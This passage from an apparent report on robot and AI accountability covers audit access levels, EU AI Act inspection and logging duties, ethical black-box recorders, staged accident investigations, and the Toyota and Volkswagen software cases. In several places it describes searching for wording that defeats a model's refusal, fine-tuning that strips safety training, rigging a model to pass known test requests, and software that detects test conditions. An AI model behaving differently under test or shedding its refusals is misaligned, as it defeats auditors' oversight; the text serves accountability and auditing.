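| Certifiers | 3, plus training data details | Test reports, a simulation of the robot, and an account of the data used to train the planner |
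| Accident investigators | 3 | A log of inputs, commands, movements and plans in an open format |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Risk assessments, quality certificates and the audit trail behind them |

Two of these targets are harder to meet than they appear. One of them, explaining the last action on request, was beyond the state of the art for robots in 2021. A language model can now easily produce an explanation, but it may be untrue, so the button should show the stored plan and the accompanying camera frame.

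The same problem rules out level 4 for investigators. The company can record why a robot went to the dock, because those trips follow a written rule, but not why the planner chose a route. Even level 3 requires a standard format. Winfield and colleagues knew of none for robots in general, so the company might have to adapt the draft written for social robots.

Designers may make little use of these levels. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them. Of the 36 who answered, 30 agreed that designing for transparency was important, and 23 of 36 found it difficult. In the interviews, each person considered one of user levels 1 to 3 for either a video site's moderation or a lender's credit scores. Four found the level appropriate, eleven found it appropriate only under certain conditions and seven did not. One engineer complained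 that he couldn't tell whether a system had reached level 1, because the description didn't specify who the users were or what they needed to know. This complaint is serious because the standard's levels are meant to be testable. But the sample was small, most of the interviewees worked in France, and nobody discussed a robot, though "what did it just do?" is a more natural question about a robot than about a credit score.

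A more recent international standard, ISO/IEC 12792 (2025), lists what a maker might disclose about an AI system, including its recommended and precluded uses. The maker still has to decide who gets which information.

For robots, there may also be nobody to receive the material. *ARC* (2026) notes that existing robot safety standards cover physical behaviour, such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a system recognises the limits of its authority or copes with an ambiguous instruction. A certifier could pass the site robot without examining its planner. Commercial auditors examine software AI, but *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) found that such services were still limited for robots. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) points out that if a hobbyist's second-hand robot injures a visitor at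 home, no agency is responsible for finding out why.

### From outputs to internals

Suppose a certifier wants to examine the planner to find out whether a supervisor could use the robot to follow a colleague. What she can learn depends on how much of the system the company lets her inspect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

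With black-box access, the certifier can give the system inputs and look at its outputs. She might type 500 requests to follow someone and find that the system refuses them all. One success would have proved a fault, but there are far too many possible requests for her to rule one out by testing. She also can't examine the parts separately. If a filter in front of the planner blocked the requests, she won't learn what the planner would do for a customer who got round the filter.

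Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. If the planner refused each time but gave compliance a 49% chance, the certifier has reason to worry, which she could not have known from the outputs alone.

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for material about how the company built and deployed the system. This covers several steps that a company could open one at a time:

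- Records of deployment can show whether anybody has already used a robot to follow a colleague.
- Documents, such as internal test reports, tell the certifier what the company tried, what it found and what it did about it. She can then spend her time on what the company didn't test.
- Source code shows her where the filter is and who can switch it off. It tells her much less about the planner.
- Training data may reveal where a problem came from. If the company trained the planner partly on footage from security patrols, that could explain why it is good at keeping a person in view.

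White-box access lets the certifier examine the model itself, including its trained numbers (the weights) and the intermediate values it computes (the activations). She can use these to search mathematically for wording that defeats the refusal, including apparent gibberish that no human tester would think to type. She can also train the model a little further to see how easily its refusals disappear. And she may find evidence that a capability is absent, which is hard to get from outputs alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot suspected of flattering its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the chatbot's internals whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against such flattery than a collection of balanced answers. They acknowledge that the methods for reading internals are imperfect.

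These kinds of access can't all be ranked on one scale from less to more. A certifier with every number in the planner but no documents could not check what data it learned from, and one with only the documents could not run it. The company's own access may also be limited. If it rents its language model from a supplier and reaches it over the internet, it has only black-box access to that part of its robot and can't give a certifier more. It would need to settle access for certifiers in the supply contract, before an accident.

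*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the system, works regardless of what is inside, and carries less risk than deeper access. It also suits AI systems because an auditor can query them repeatedly, though this advantage mostly applies to the planner running on a computer. Testing the whole robot on a wet staircase takes an afternoon, and conditions may change before the test can be repeated. The argument is compatible with Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box access is insufficient, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose which kind of access they had. The public needs to know this because "an independent expert examined the planner" could describe either a year studying its weights or a morning typing queries.

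### Trade secrets and rigged tests

Companies usually object that deeper access would expose trade secrets. In 2021, while the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is somewhat plausible for a learned model, whose code explains little about its behavior, but that is mainly a reason to show auditors the model and its training data as well.

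In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in a law review in 2019, Katyal (2026) objects that American courts too often deny defendants the source code of software that produced the evidence used to convict them.

In practice, an inspector can examine a secret without taking it away. Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors remote access through an interface that lets them run analyses on the model without obtaining its weights. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock version of the model and data. For deeper work, they could visit a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, would address the risk that auditors disclose what they learn. Casper and colleagues add that employees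 may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

This seems a good answer for a company of any size, though designing an interface that is both flexible and secure was still an open problem when they wrote. For instance, some combinations of harmless-looking outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. They propose letting a developer object to a particular request and having someone else decide. A company that rules on its own objections will probably uphold many of them.

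Inspection can also go wrong when the company knows too much about the tests. If it learns which 500 requests the certifier will type, it can train the planner to refuse those without fixing the underlying fault. The remedy is to keep the requests secret. Giving the certifier deeper access also helps, because a model's internals are harder to rig than its answers to a known list.

### Inspection rights under the AI Act

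The AI Act gives most of its inspection rights to officials and customers, and a narrow one to people affected by a decision. The software that scores workers is a better example than the site robot on its ordinary rounds, because the Act lists evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use, while machines now fall largely outside its direct reach.

Before selling the software, the company must write technical documentation for the authorities, not the public, explaining how the software works and how the company developed and tested it. The refinery, as deployer, gets instructions for use that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to interpret its output. Under Article 9 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the company must also consider how much technical knowledge it can expect the deployer to have, and train the deployer's staff where appropriate.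 The company therefore could not easily defend itself by pointing to a manual that only its own engineers could follow.

Under the Act's rules on human oversight, the company must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. A manager at the refinery who sees the score but not the photographs it is based on can hardly do this.

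Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, have the broadest access. Article 74 gives them the documentation and the training and testing data. They can see the source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and have exhausted checks based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. Code is therefore a last resort, which is closer to Google's position than to Casper and colleagues'. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documentation. Officials must keep trade secrets and source code confidential.

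Article 86 gives the worker with the formal warning a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. He must ask the refinery, which can explain the score only as well as the company's instructions and logs allow. The driver in the loading bay has no such right, because no one used the robot's output to make a decision about him. He would need an investigator or a court to obtain the records.

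Farooq and Iqbal would let a right to explanation vary with the decision's effect on the person, its complexity and urgency, privacy, security, and whether an understandable explanation is technically feasible. The last condition could give the company a reason to choose a model that nobody understands, because doing so would let it escape the duty to explain. Farooq and Iqbal cite an argument that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones. Before accepting that an explanation is infeasible, a regulator could ask whether a simple formula would have scored the workers just as well.

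The supplier of the robot's language model falls under separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission can demand the supplier's documents. If these are insufficient, or if the Commission suspects serious risks on a European scale, it can evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code. The Commission can then examine a part of the robot that the robot company may be unable to inspect.

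### When openness helps the wrong people

The British research councils' group did not settle whether openness about robots should have limits. Farooq and Iqbal warn that malicious users could exploit detailed explanations. For example, a thief who learns that the robot ignores anyone in a high-visibility vest could wear one to avoid detection. Winfield and colleagues concede that transparency conflicts with security, "where lack of transparency is often a first line of defence", and with privacy. A log that shows why the robot turned left may also reveal the identity of a worker who was crying in the corridor.

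How serious the conflict is depends on what the company would disclose. Cryptographers have long held that a lock should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. If the company follows that rule for the connector that recognises approved payloads, it can show outsiders the whole design and keep only the keys secret. A connector that works only while its design is secret is already a weak safeguard, and the company would be better off if an inspector found the weakness before a customer used it to attach a gun.

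The planner's weights are different because no small part of them acts as a key. Anyone who has them can train the model further, and Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. A buyer with the weights could probably remove the planner's refusal to follow people, and the company could not take the weights back. But outside researchers have historically done most of their evaluations on models whose weights and data were openly available, so closing a model reduces scrutiny as well as misuse. Few researchers are likely to volunteer to inspect such a specialised planner, while every customer has a possible use for a robot that follows people. The company should probably keep the weights closed and invite inspectors in. If the planner runs on the robot itself, though, the company has also shipped 1,000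 copies of the weights, and their secrecy depends on the encryption on each robot.

Tiered access handles much of this conflict. The public can know that the robot films and who keeps the footage. The driver can see the frames of his own accident, with other people's faces blurred. The refinery can have the logs for its own site, and certifiers and authorities can examine the planner under supervision. But a company could still cite the risk of misuse to refuse any awkward request. If it refuses an investigator on those grounds, it should have to explain who would misuse the material and how, and why inspection in a supervised room would not prevent it.

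Even generous access may achieve little. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and that transparency doesn't help them if they have no power to change anything. They recommended examining the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself. Schor and colleagues describe a "transparency paradox", in which large amounts of information make a system harder to understand. The company could give the driver's lawyer 40 terabytes of sensor data and truthfully claim to have withheld nothing. Winfield and colleagues asked, but did not settle, whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect all its parts but can't understand its behaviour.

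Inspection can still be useful despite Ananny and Crawford's argument. An engineer can learn from a replay that removing the trolley keeps the robot off the stairs, even if she never finds out how the planner represents a trolley. Ananny and Crawford's point about power is harder to answer. A safety officer may discover that the robots take the stairs whenever someone blocks the walkway, but have no authority to withdraw them. When the company decides who may see each record, it should therefore also decide who can stop the robots because of what they find in it.

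## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

Permission to inspect a robot's records is useful only if the robot kept them. Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed an equivalent event recorder for robots. They call it "ethical" because they think using robots among people without one would be irresponsible.

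Charisi and colleagues expected that if the recorder stored the internal states of a robot's ethical governor (a component that checks actions against ethical rules), an investigator could discover "exactly why" the robot had made a wrong decision. That is plausible when a person wrote the rules. The site robot's planner follows no such rules, and nobody could tell from its internal numbers why it took the stairs. The recorder doesn't need to store these numbers, because an engineer who has the planner's exact input and version can compute them again later.

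### What the draft standard would store

In 2022 the group published a draft specification, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, for robots that interact directly with people. Winfield (2022), in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, called it incomplete, since it covers only the data and their format. One record in the log identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person to contact. Another works as an index, with the dates of the oldest and newest entries. All the others describe what the robot was doing, and they have room for the following:

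| Kind of data | Examples |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Touch, infrared and temperature readings, tilt and acceleration, camera stills, sound clips, users' commands |
| Internal state | Battery level, wireless connection |
| Decisions | A numbered code for the decision, with a reason in words if there is one |
| Actions | The position each motor was told to reach, the position it did reach, and any reply to the user |

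Recording both the commanded and actual motor positions helps an investigator locate a fault. If the planner told a leg to stop and the leg kept moving, the investigator should look for a mechanical fault rather than a fault in the planner.

However, almost everything in the table is optional. An operating record must include the time, its own length and a checksum, which is a short number for detecting errors. A maker could therefore follow the draft without recording what happened at any of the times it stores.

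Each record has one time from the recorder's clock and another from the robot's, because the clocks may disagree. An error of a minute could lead an investigator to match the robot's movements with the wrong stretch of the refinery's security video. Such errors are easy to make. In the draft's sample log, a command to resume is timed at 08:40:27 but appears between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40, presumably because of a copying mistake.

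Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't interfere with the robot. The button that explains the robot's last action would break this rule, as a footnote in the draft acknowledges, because the robot would have to read its own recorder to answer. The site robot can avoid this by saving each plan twice, once in the recorder and once in ordinary memory for the button to use.

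### Three staged accidents

In the RoboTIPS project, Winfield, Jirotka and their colleagues tested the recorder by staging robot accidents and having people investigate them. The accidents involved a care robot in 2022, a toy robot dog in 2023 and, in 2024, an exoskeleton (a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things).

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated accident in which volunteers play the victim, the witnesses, the managers and the manufacturer's representative. Only the victim knows the whole story beforehand, so the others discover the accident or its aftermath as it unfolds, and they improvise their lines. Two investigators, who know only what type of robot was involved, then inspect the scene, interview everyone and read the log.

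The care-robot story first appeared as written fiction in Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), *Robot Accident Investigation*. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and her robot wanders about the flat instead of raising the alarm. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to her smart home hub, that its sensors were producing bad data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection, but it contains no record of the fall. From interviews, the investigators learn that Rose had climbed on a chair without her alarm bracelet. They also learn that a cleaner regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which the log would not have recorded and which had almost certainly damaged the sensors. They then test each suspected cause by asking whether its supposed effect would have happened without it.

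That version illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because the same people invented the evidence and the answer. In the live version, five volunteers in Bristol acted out the story with a Pepper humanoid robot, and the investigators correctly worked out the robot's role. For the robot dog, RoboTIPS staged only the investigation, to avoid simulating psychological harm to a child. The investigators used the log and interviews to trace the dog's strange behaviour, which in the story was caused by a software virus.

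The exoskeleton case has the fullest published account. Paul, who wears the exoskeleton in a warehouse, gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting alone. A box then drops on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding, while his manager suspects he was upset and made a wrong movement.

The investigators used the log to settle that disagreement. The recorder stored 12 values once a second, and all of them went to zero when Paul fell, so the investigators concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had planned a power cut and carried it out safely, when Paul was not moving a box. But the log did not record Paul's decision to go on working without a supervisor, which only the witnesses could describe.

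The scuffle remained unresolved. Mike said that Paul had pushed him with the exoskeleton's extra strength, and Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movements at the time, which favours Paul, but a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the recorder. The investigators therefore had little confidence in either account.

They also found the data hard to read and wanted a tool to play them back. In retrospect, they would have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions, though they warned that a log can be persuasive even when it is incomplete. For example, a row of zeros could mean either that nothing happened or that the recorder had failed. They recommended adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is powered up and working.

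These trials are encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The published accounts don't mention a second team investigating the same accident without the log, so it is hard to tell how much the recorder helped. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had also co-written the 2020 proposal. None of the three cases depended on why a learned model chose one action over another, so the staircase would be a harder test. Pepper followed a predefined routine, and the exoskeleton lost power.

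### What to record, and how often

To reconstruct the site robot's decision, the company needs rather more than the draft requires:

- the supervisor's request, with the name of the account that sent it
- everything else the planner received, including its standing instructions, the site map and the camera image
- the plan that came back, and any later change to it
- the commands to the legs, and what the legs did
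- any moment when a person or a safety system overrode the plan
- a heartbeat.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same input can produce a different plan the next time. The company should also save the random seed, the number that determines those choices. Without it, an engineer may have to run the same input many times and count how often the robot takes the stairs.

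The safety officer could also ask the robot what happened. Salvini (2025) examines the ethical and legal implications of robots acting as witnesses. The robot's answer belongs in the log with its own time stamp, marked as output the model produced after the accident.

For motors and short-range sensors, the draft suggests a record every two seconds as a default. That may be enough for a slow wheeled robot, but a four-legged one can slip and fall between two records. Suppose the company stores 20 values instead, ten times a second, at 4 bytes each. That makes 800 bytes a second, or about 23 MB in an eight-hour day. Pictures take up far more space:

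| What one robot keeps | Storage over 30 days |
|---|---|
| 20 values, ten times a second | 0.69 GB |
| A 0.3 MB still image every 10 seconds | 26 GB |
| Continuous video at 2 Mbit/s | 216 GB |
| A 40-second video clip for each incident | 10 MB per incident |

Continuous video from all 1,000 robots takes up 216 terabytes a month. Keeping incident clips instead is tempting because 100 of them fit in 1 GB.

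But the robot saves a clip only if something signals an incident, such as a jolt. In the loading bay it was standing still, and the driver may have caught its leg too lightly to trigger the sensor. If the sensor did go off, the clip covers only the seconds around the fall. The planner had chosen the stairs minutes earlier, on another floor, so the company has no picture of whatever was blocking the walkway. The robot also wouldn't save a clip of misuse that involves no jolt, such as a supervisor using it to follow a colleague for a week.

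A reasonable compromise is to save the image the planner used each time it made or changed a plan. At 200 plans a day and 0.3 MB an image, that is 1.8 GB a month. This keeps the picture that matters most for the staircase, but events between plans, such as I-beams swinging past or a person stepping out for a moment, may not be recorded.

### How long to keep it

When the recorder in the draft standard is full, it overwrites its oldest records. A robot that records video continuously would fill 64 GB of storage in about nine working days. If the refinery put the robot back to work after the accident and the driver's lawyer wrote two weeks later, the video would be gone. The company can prevent this by letting the site lock the log, and by locking it automatically whenever someone files an accident report.

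As a minimum, the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as the company's software for scoring maintenance workers, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the records must help people to identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its release and to monitor its operation. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the Act doesn't prescribe a format. Under this wording, a provider could probably defend a fairly sparse log, even one that didn't let a worker find out which photographs had lowered his score.

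Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same six-month minimum for deployers. For the scoring software, these duties start on 2 December 2027. Six months is short for a legal dispute, since a worker who receives a warning in January and first sees a lawyer in August may find that the refinery has lawfully deleted the evidence.

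The law is less settled for the robot itself, because the Act no longer applies directly to machinery after the 2026 amendment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists what the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation. The list includes the provider's duty to keep logs and the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, among them automatic recording, but not the deployer's duty in Article 26. If the Commission goes no further than the list, the robot company will have to keep the logs it controls, but the refinery may have no matching duty for logs on its own servers.

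The Machinery Regulation also has a rule on recording the safety decisions that software makes. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, which IBF Solutions lists as a correction from 14 January. The rule covers the planner only if planning a route is a safety function, which is unsettled.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the wait for the AI requirements, which could last until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. EUROGIP explains that machine makers may meanwhile rely on standards written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani reply that standards can't create protections that the law does not guarantee. They have a point, but the robot company has little reason to wait for the law or the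 standards, since storing its 20 values for a full year takes 8.4 GB per robot, about as much as nine hours of continuous video.

### Detecting tampering and identifying the version

The draft standard's checksum can reveal that a record was damaged by accident, but a dishonest employee can edit the record and compute a new checksum to match. According to Help Net Security, if a regulator asks the company months later to prove that nobody modified the log, an ordinary log can't provide that proof.

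The usual remedy is a chain of cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and with a good method nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. Each new record includes the fingerprint of the record before it, so changing one entry at 9:14 breaks every link after it. The company could still rewrite the whole chain, so each robot should send its latest fingerprint to the refinery every evening. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, 1,000 robots would send 32 kilobytes a day.

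A chain only shows that a record hasn't changed since the robot wrote it. If someone has taped over the camera, the record will be unaltered but will show only tape. Machine makers may soon have more specific guidance, because a draft European standard on protecting machines from corruption is meant to help with designing logging and evidence collection, among other things, according to iTeh's listing, *Safety of machinery* (2026).

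Without version numbers in the records, even an honest investigation can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the accident happens on Tuesday morning and the robots install a new planner that night. On Wednesday an engineer runs the stored images through the new planner, unaware that a different one was running during the accident. The robot stays off the stairs in her test, so the company puts the accident down to chance.

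The draft standard does little to prevent this. It makes the robot's version number optional, has no dedicated field for a model's version, and provides only one identifying record per log for the robot, however many updates the robot has received. The site robot should therefore attach fingerprints of the planner's weights, the surrounding software, the standing instructions and the site map to every plan, since a change to any of them could send it down the stairs.

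The company must also keep the old versions, or the fingerprints will identify versions that no longer exist. This takes little storage. A planner with 8 billion numbers at 2 bytes each takes up 16 GB, so 12 monthly versions take up 192 GB for the whole fleet, less than one robot's video for a month. If the company rents its language model, its contract must require the supplier to identify each version and keep it available, or the supplier may retire the model before anyone investigates.

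### Who holds the records

If the robots send everything to the company and the refinery keeps no copy, the company decides what an investigator will see. Winfield and colleagues describe Rose's family in the story as "totally reliant on the goodwill of the robot manufacturer". They add that investigators of fatal crashes involving automated cars have had to rely on manufacturers for data from proprietary recorders. The dispute over Tesla's crash data also stems from this dependence.

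Giving the only copy to the refinery would not be much better, since it might want to protect a supervisor who sent the robot where it shouldn't have gone. Both should hold a copy, in a format that an outsider can read without the company's software. Then neither could hide an incident by deleting its own copy.

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports a proposal to go further and require companies to publish their recorder data and what they learn from interviews, so that independent analysts can look for safety improvements. This could work well for leg positions and battery levels, which other makers of walking robots might learn from. But publishing the images would expose the refinery's layout and everybody who works there.

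Under aviation's stricter rule, investigators of major air accidents may use the information they collect only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims, so that people will speak openly. The refinery could adopt part of this rule by promising not to use the logs to discipline people for slow work. If it breaks the promise, someone will probably start covering cameras. It can't adopt the whole rule, because the driver may need the same log to claim compensation.

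The people the robot films have the most to lose from extensive record-keeping. Blurring their faces before storage would protect them, but an engineer who later replays the blurred images through the planner may get a different plan from the one the robot followed. The company could keep the original images encrypted, require both its own key and the refinery's to open them, and delete them after 30 days unless someone has reported an accident or misuse. It could keep the log of commands and movements for a year. If a worker discovers in month five that a supervisor has been using the robot to follow her, the images will be gone, but the log will still contain the supervisor's account name and every place the robot went.

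## Examining code, behaviour and learned models

An investigator who has access and records still has to work out what they mean. To explain the staircase, she can read the ordinary code around the planner, run the robot and watch it, or try to find out what the planner's trained numbers do. The best evidence on reading code and testing comes from cars, because several teams have examined the same car software and publicly disagreed about it.

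### Two reviews of Toyota's throttle software

Starting with the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and its throttle with sensors, a motor and software. Some Toyota drivers complained that their cars had sped up by themselves, and in 2010 NHTSA, the US road safety agency, asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be the cause.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) is mostly about the 2005 Camry. NASA's engineers had unrestricted access to the design and to more than 280,000 lines of code. They worked on Toyota's premises from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. and sent questions to Japan for staff to answer overnight. They ran three programs that search code for likely mistakes. According to NASA's software appendix, such tools produce remarkably few of the same warnings,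 so a maker that runs only one will miss a good deal. The engineers also built simplified models of the most suspect parts and had a computer explore every possible sequence of events in them. This turned up some potential faults, but all of them required unrealistic delays.

The team found no software fault that would open the throttle by itself, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, was less careful, announcing that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas", according to IEEE Spectrum.

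Two years later an Oklahoma jury reached a different conclusion. Jean Bookout had crashed a 2005 Camry in September 2007, and her passenger had died. The plaintiffs' lawyers hired Michael Barr, a software engineer. *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) describes how he led seven engineers who read the code in a secure room in Maryland and examined several things that NASA had not had time for.

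Barr's theory, set out in his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, starts with the 24 small programs, or tasks, that the engine computer keeps running. The operating system keeps a list of active tasks, and an error in a single bit of that list can stop one of them. A task he called Task X turned the pedal's position into a throttle command and also contained the main fail-safes. If it stopped, the throttle could stay at its last setting while the fail-safes stopped too. In one test with the cruise control set at 68 mph, the car passed 90 mph after the task had stopped, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

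NASA had missed this partly because it had incomplete or wrong information:

| Part of the system | What NASA had | What Barr reported |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of memory errors | Toyota's word that the main chip had it | The 2005 model had none |
| Spare copies of critical values | A belief that Toyota always kept them | Some had no copy, including the throttle command |
| The stack, memory that fills up as parts of a program call one another | A maximum of 41% full | Up to 94% full |
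| The separate chip that monitors the main one | No source code | Source code, which his team reviewed |

NASA's engineers had reason to doubt the stack figure, because Toyota had obtained it from a tool that can't handle recursion, where a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. The code had recursion in three places, and the engineers traced one by hand and left the others unanalysed.

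According to the NZ Herald, Toyota's lawyer argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. The jury found "reckless disregard" and awarded $1.5 million to each victim. Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages.

In 2015 NHTSA rejected Barr's theory when a Corolla owner cited it in a petition. The Corolla had different software, but the agency assessed the theory anyway. It objected that Barr had named no specific defect and had stopped Task X only by injecting a fault. If the task had ever failed on the road, drivers should have complained of dead accelerator pedals and of engines losing power when they braked. The agency found no sign of either in the complaints it had received or in warranty data.

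The main disagreement is about a driver who is already braking. Barr's tests showed that a driver whose foot was on the brake when the task stopped had to lift it completely before a fail-safe would act. NHTSA replied that the throttle would then be stuck at idle, so the car would brake normally. For the theory to explain the Oklahoma crash, something must also have opened the throttle. Barr suggested that a single memory error could both stop the task and open the throttle, but the agency said nobody had demonstrated this. Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, points to some physical evidence for an open throttle, 150 feet of skid marks, though he was also an expert for the plaintiffs.

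Barr showed that one memory error could disable both the throttle control and most of its protection. This is a serious flaw, but it is much less clear that it caused the crash. He conceded in his slides that he could not identify the responsible defect with complete certainty, because restarting the car erased the evidence. NASA had also noted that nobody could recover the state of the software from before an incident. An event recorder could have settled more of this dispute than more months of studying the code.

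The two reviews also applied different standards of proof. NASA looked for a fault it could tie to the complaints, while the jury had to decide only whether a software fault was more likely than not. A certifier should therefore agree in advance with the robot company on what would count as a failure. She should also check the company's important answers herself. If the company says a separate chip cuts power to the legs when the planner freezes, she can ask for that chip's code and freeze the planner during a walk to see whether the robot stops.

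### Why source code may not be enough, or necessary

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing an automated system's source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability, though campaigners often ask for it.

The paper supports the claim that examining code is insufficient with the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that endangered most internet users. The flaw sat in public code for two years. Experts who reviewed the code missed it, as did the best commercial tools for finding this type of error. Reading code also reveals little about the conditions it runs in, such as the version of the supporting software or the time of day, and either can change the result.

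Even if the company gives the refinery worker its full scoring program, he can't tell from the code whether the company used that version to produce his low score. And if the program is a learned model, Kroll and colleagues note, its source code reveals very little about the rule behind his score.

Kroll and colleagues base their case that disclosure is unnecessary on cryptography. The company could publish a short code, called a commitment, that fixes its scoring rule without revealing it. After the warning, it could use a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to show that the score came from that rule and the worker's own data. The worker would then know that his manager hadn't invented the score, but not whether the rule was any good. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call what they can guarantee "procedural regularity",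 meaning that the company applied the same announced rules consistently.

Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie outside the code. Suppose the refinery assigns its migrant workers to the worst-lit unit, where sound repairs look shoddy in photographs. The company can prove that it applied the same formula to everyone, but the migrants will still get lower scores. To find out why, someone has to compare scores between units and inspect the lighting.

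Mathematics also limits what anyone can learn from code. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of its behaviour, such as never sending an unsafe command. Engineers can still prove such things about a particular program if they design it to make the proof possible. The robot company could put its speed limit in a short, ordinary program between the planner and the legs. A reviewer might then prove that no command above the limit gets through, whatever the planner outputs, though she could not hope to prove the same about the planner itself.

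### What clean tests prove

Suppose the certifier gives the planner 3,000 ordinary requests and every plan is safe. If the true rate of unsafe plans is *p*, the chance of 3,000 safe plans in a row is (1 − *p*)^3000. When *p* is 0.1%, that chance is about 5%, so she can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. For any series of trials with no unsafe plans, this 95% upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

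A fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 200 plans a day makes 200,000 plans daily, so a rate of 0.1% would mean 200 unsafe plans every day. To be equally confident of no more than one a day, the certifier would need about 600,000 trials without a failure.

By the same arithmetic, Toyota's vehicle tests appear too short to rule out rare failures. Koopman reports that the company drove about 35 million test miles and also tested parts of the software separately. NASA estimated roughly one report of unintended acceleration per 1.4 billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate was no higher than that, Toyota would have needed about 4.2 billion miles without an incident, 120 times as many as it drove. Koopman concludes that vehicle testing cannot find all rare failures, so safety also has to come from the design and from how engineers develop the software.

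The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If all 3,000 requests are versions of "check the pumps" in one dry building, they reveal very little about wet stairs. Testers can improve on random requests by choosing cases likely to cause failures, such as blocked exits, contradictory instructions or a supervisor who wants a colleague followed. A failure in such a test is useful evidence, but a clean result does not give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the tester chose the cases for their difficulty.

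The calculation also assumes that the software doesn't behave differently during a test, and Volkswagen deliberately broke that assumption.

### How Volkswagen's software passed its tests

Regulators used to test car emissions mainly in laboratories, where the car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. A team at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met it on the road as well.

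The road tests revealed the gap but not its cause, which might have been a faulty part or an unusually demanding route. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused Volkswagen of using software to get round the rules.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) later traced Volkswagen's method by analysing firmware, the finished program inside a car's engine computer, so they did not need the source code. The software compared the distance the car had covered since starting with the distances expected in standard tests. While these matched, it kept the emission controls in the cleaner mode. Once the driver departed from the pattern, it could switch to a dirtier one. A Fiat 500X used a simpler method, cutting back its emission controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, while the standard European test lasted just under 20 minutes.

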